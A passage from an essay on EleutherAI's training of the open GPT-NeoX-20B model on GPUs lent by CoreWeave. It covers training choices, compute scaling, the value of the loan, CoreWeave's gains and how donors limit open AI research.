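These crashes were less serious than losing a preemptible TPU slice, because the volunteers still had the machine and could restart as soon as they had cleared the disk. With CoreWeave's GPUs, EleutherAI no longer risked the owner taking the hardware back in the middle of a run. But EleutherAI and CoreWeave both had to learn how to operate the new cluster.

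With only a single long run, Black and colleagues also could not test different training settings at full size, so they chose values between those OpenAI had used for its 13- and 175-billion-parameter models. They think these values were almost certainly not the best. They also found a small mistake in the design of the model's layers too late to restart training. Tests on smaller models suggested that it did no harm.

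EleutherAI did get to decide when to stop training. It had planned to release the model at the end of 2021, after one pass through the Pile, its own training dataset of about 300 billion tokens. The model was still improving then, so the group started a second pass and continued until late January. At the cluster's average speed, the extra training took about four weeks. CoreWeave evidently let the volunteers keep all 96 GPUs throughout, which was generous compared with the seven days Google offered the 17-year-old who wanted to copy GPT-2.

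### Twenty billion parameters instead of 175 billion

The finished model had about a ninth as many parameters as GPT-3, but it was the largest dense language model of its kind whose parameters anyone could download. (A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, whereas some larger models use only a fraction of them.) Its nearest open rival was a 13-billion-parameter model from FairSeq, Meta's software project for language models. Black and colleagues compared the two on 32 tests. GPT-NeoX-20B did better on 22 and worse on four, and the differences on the other six were too small to favor either model.

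GPT-NeoX-20B held the record for about three months. In May 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a copy of GPT-3, to researchers who applied for it. By the end of the year, GPT-NeoX-20B was in a three-way tie for sixth place among public models, by EleutherAI's count.

The cluster probably had enough memory to train a model like GPT-3, since its 3,840 gigabytes were nearly twice what GPT-3 required. But training on its 96 GPUs would have taken 14 months. To finish in the 76 days that GPT-NeoX-20B took, EleutherAI would have needed around 530 GPUs working as efficiently. The chip shortage and CoreWeave's budget were both obstacles to getting that many.

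Black later told a researcher studying the spread of such models that the group probably could have replicated GPT-3 if CoreWeave had offered more GPUs. After reading a sceptical draft, he put the chance that the team had the necessary skill and lacked only the computing power at 40 to 50 per cent. The researcher still thought this overconfident, because the team had never attempted a run of that size and would have met unforeseen problems, but gave it a better than 20 per cent chance of succeeding by February 2022 if it had had enough computing power from the start.

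The lower figure seems closer to the truth. Every group that had built a model on GPT-3's scale had at least ten people, with the possible exception of one large open collaboration, whereas two people did most of the work on GPT-NeoX-20B. Biderman thought the group had probably been a bit lucky to need so little testing even at 20 billion parameters. Both numbers are at best informed guesses, and both leave a real possibility that the shortage of GPUs alone prevented an open GPT-3.

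The number of parameters also turned out to be a poor target. In March 2022 Google's AI laboratory DeepMind published a study, known as Chinchilla after its model, on how to divide a fixed amount of computing between model size and training text. It found that models like GPT-3 were much too large for the amount of text they were trained on. The best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter, and GPT-3 had fewer than two. EleutherAI had reached roughly the right ratio by extending its training run, but it says this happened "completely by happenstance".

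By DeepMind's formula, a model with 15 billion parameters trained on about 1.2 trillion tokens should predict text as well as GPT-3, using a third of the computing that GPT-3's training took. CoreWeave's 96 GPUs could have trained it in under five months. EleutherAI would have needed four times as much text as the Pile contained, and equally good prediction does not guarantee equally good answers on every test. But the cluster was apparently large enough to train a model in GPT-3's class. In 2021 the volunteers had no way of knowing that they should train a smaller model on much more text.

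### What CoreWeave got for its GPUs

EleutherAI used the cluster for about 2,750 hours, or 264,000 GPU-hours, including trial runs and evaluation. Google Cloud charged about $2.90 an hour for the same chip in 2022, so the loan would have been worth roughly $770,000 at that rate. CoreWeave's cost was surely lower, since it owned the GPUs and could rent them out afterwards. The loan's value at Google's rate is not far above the $500,000 of TPU time that Google had given the two Brown students in 2019.

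CoreWeave's first return from the project was a product to sell. It set up GooseAI as a joint venture with Anlatan, the company behind the story-writing service NovelAI, and sold access to GPT-NeoX-20B there a week before the model was available for public download. The name came from an EleutherAI joke in April 2021, when the group announced that it was rebranding as GooseAI to build a search engine for geese. In its announcement, CoreWeave promised savings of over 70 per cent compared with well-known services. Its blog post about the launch gives that figure in one place and 50 per cent in another, so neither is a reliable measurement.

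The week between the two releases was hard on the volunteers, who had publicly promised the download for 9 February and had to write the paper and finish the evaluations in what they call a "mad dash". Their first blog post had also reported that the model did worse than FairSeq's on standard tests. A bug in the code that merged the pieces of the model into one file had lowered its scores. The paper gave the correct results, but a year later people were still asking EleutherAI why its model had been a disappointment. The bug and the public deadline were EleutherAI's own fault, but a single release with the paper ready might have spared it some of the confusion.

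CoreWeave probably gained more from the experience than from GooseAI. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, said on the *All-In* podcast, recorded at an Nvidia conference, that CoreWeave had not known how to run GPUs for neural networks, so it bought some A100s and donated them to people who could hardly complain if the service was poor (transcript, *Four CEOs on the Future of AI*, 2026). He said the volunteers kept telling the company what needed fixing, and he called the GPUs "the tuition we paid to learn how to run this business".

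This fits what Leahy said in 2021 about testing the hardware for CoreWeave, and the two weeks spent on InfiniBand. Intrator also said that the volunteers went back to their day jobs, asked their employers for the same infrastructure, and so "launched our business". That claim is harder to check. The story is convenient for a company that sells to AI researchers, and he told it about five years after the event. The employers EleutherAI lists for its departing members include OpenAI, which became a CoreWeave customer, but not Inflection, the start-up that Intrator named as his first large commercial client.

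By March 2025 CoreWeave had a market value of about $19 billion (Fortune, 2025). Most of that value must have come from the rush to buy computing power after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and little of it from EleutherAI's few volunteers. But the volunteers helped CoreWeave learn to run a training cluster before the rush began, and that help was probably worth far more than the rental of 96 GPUs.

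EleutherAI got what it had asked for. It paid nothing for the GPUs and published the model and code under terms that let anyone use them, including CoreWeave's competitors.

The volunteers could use a cluster worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, but they lacked money. "Financial limitations" stopped them from running the full set of tests on GPT-3, which OpenAI charged for using. Researchers who wanted to use GPT-NeoX-20B also had to find their own hardware. Black and colleagues recommend two high-end gaming GPUs or one professional card just to run it, and much more to train it further. They conclude that opening up language models also means giving people access to computing infrastructure, and they offered to help researchers who had none.

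### Other ways to pay for open models

After the release, EleutherAI nearly fell apart for reasons that more GPUs would not have fixed. Its leaders left for paid jobs, and those who stayed worked mostly on projects organized elsewhere. Gao and Ben Wang went to OpenAI. Leahy founded the company Conjecture, partly because, as EleutherAI puts it, "you can't really get people to do boring things" without paying them. Biderman saw the same difficulty, since the group was training people in skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to work for nothing.

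In the summer of 2022 Biderman began planning a non-profit institute. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, gave what EleutherAI calls "critical support" while the group reorganized, and she helped contributors find funding to work part-time. The institute followed in 2023 and ran on grants and donations. Unlike a loan of chips, such money can pay for salaries and test fees as well as computing.

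Stability AI was a donor to EleutherAI and had also hired most of its members who knew how to build image models. It supported them in releasing their work openly, but the research gradually moved out of EleutherAI's server. A donor that competes for the same people can therefore change what a volunteer group works on, even if its gift has no conditions.

The group's next language models, called Pythia, were smaller. EleutherAI released them in December 2022, with between 19 million and 13 billion parameters, for studying how models develop during training. The sizes suited that research and were not the result of a donor's limits. Other organizations had by then released models as large as GPT-3, and EleutherAI felt free to do the research for which it had wanted large models. Nobody had seriously asked for the half-trained copies of GPT-NeoX-20B that had filled its disks. Pythia offered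 researchers the same kind of material in more manageable sizes, and two papers cited it within a week.

In 2022, the research collaboration BigScience used a public grant to train BLOOM, a much larger open model with 176 billion parameters. The AI company Hugging Face had started BigScience with two French public computing bodies, GENCI and IDRIS, and Biderman and another EleutherAI member worked on the project. GENCI and the research agency CNRS granted it computing time worth about €3 million on Jean Zay, a state-owned supercomputer. The grant was worth more than four times the list-price value of CoreWeave's loan, and it allowed BigScience to aim for and reach GPT-3's size.

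BLOOM had public support but still relied partly on a company. The French state supplied the machine, while Hugging Face began the project, supplied much of the paid labour and hosted the finished model. One of Hugging Face's employees appears to have been the main developer. EleutherAI, by contrast, relied on volunteers and a company's machine in 2021, and it had more trouble keeping its volunteers than keeping its GPUs.

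### How far donors limit open research

Donors limited the size of EleutherAI's models and when it could train them, so one can argue that they decide what open researchers may attempt. Google's refusal to lend enough TPUs ended the first plan for an open GPT-3, and the size of CoreWeave's cluster ended the second. The volunteers also had no control over delivery dates. But a group with no income could not have found $770,000, so without donors it would have had no 20-billion-parameter model at all. Neither company appears to have tried to influence what the models learned or to keep them closed, so EleutherAI had a good deal of freedom within those limits.

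A second donor protects a group against a gap in supply. When CoreWeave's GPUs were late, EleutherAI trained GPT-J on Google's TPUs, and without them it would have released no new language model between March 2021 and February 2022. But EleutherAI had no fast link between the TPUs and the GPUs, so it could not combine them for a single run. The largest model a group can train in a reasonable time still depends on the largest cluster that any one donor will lend.

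Portable software offers only limited protection against dependence on a supplier. With GPT-NeoX, EleutherAI could have moved from CoreWeave to another supplier of Nvidia GPUs far more easily than it had moved away from Google, but it would still have depended on Nvidia. Brian Venturo, a co-founder of CoreWeave, told The Stack that Nvidia's software is "a huge moat", because many more developers know how to use it than know TPUs or other rivals. He has an interest in saying so, but EleutherAI's choice of Nvidia's Megatron code supports his claim.

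The 2021 shortage affected suppliers of Nvidia's chips everywhere, so being able to move between GPU clouds would have done little good. A second set of programs for a different kind of chip did help, and the group had one mainly because Wang was willing to write it. Few volunteer projects can count on somebody doing that, and maintaining two sets of code takes time that they could spend on research.

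CoreWeave's offer may also be hard to repeat. In 2021 the company had GPUs on order, little idea how to run them for AI and few customers in the field. By the time of the 2026 podcast, its average contract lasted five years, and Intrator said that even its old A100s were renting for more than they had a year earlier. Lending chips for free would now mean giving up rental income, and the company no longer needs volunteers to teach it how to run GPUs for AI. A newer cloud company might still lend GPUs in return for that help. A public agency has less reason to stop lending when demand rises, because it does not build supercomputers for profit, though researchers may have to compete for time on them.
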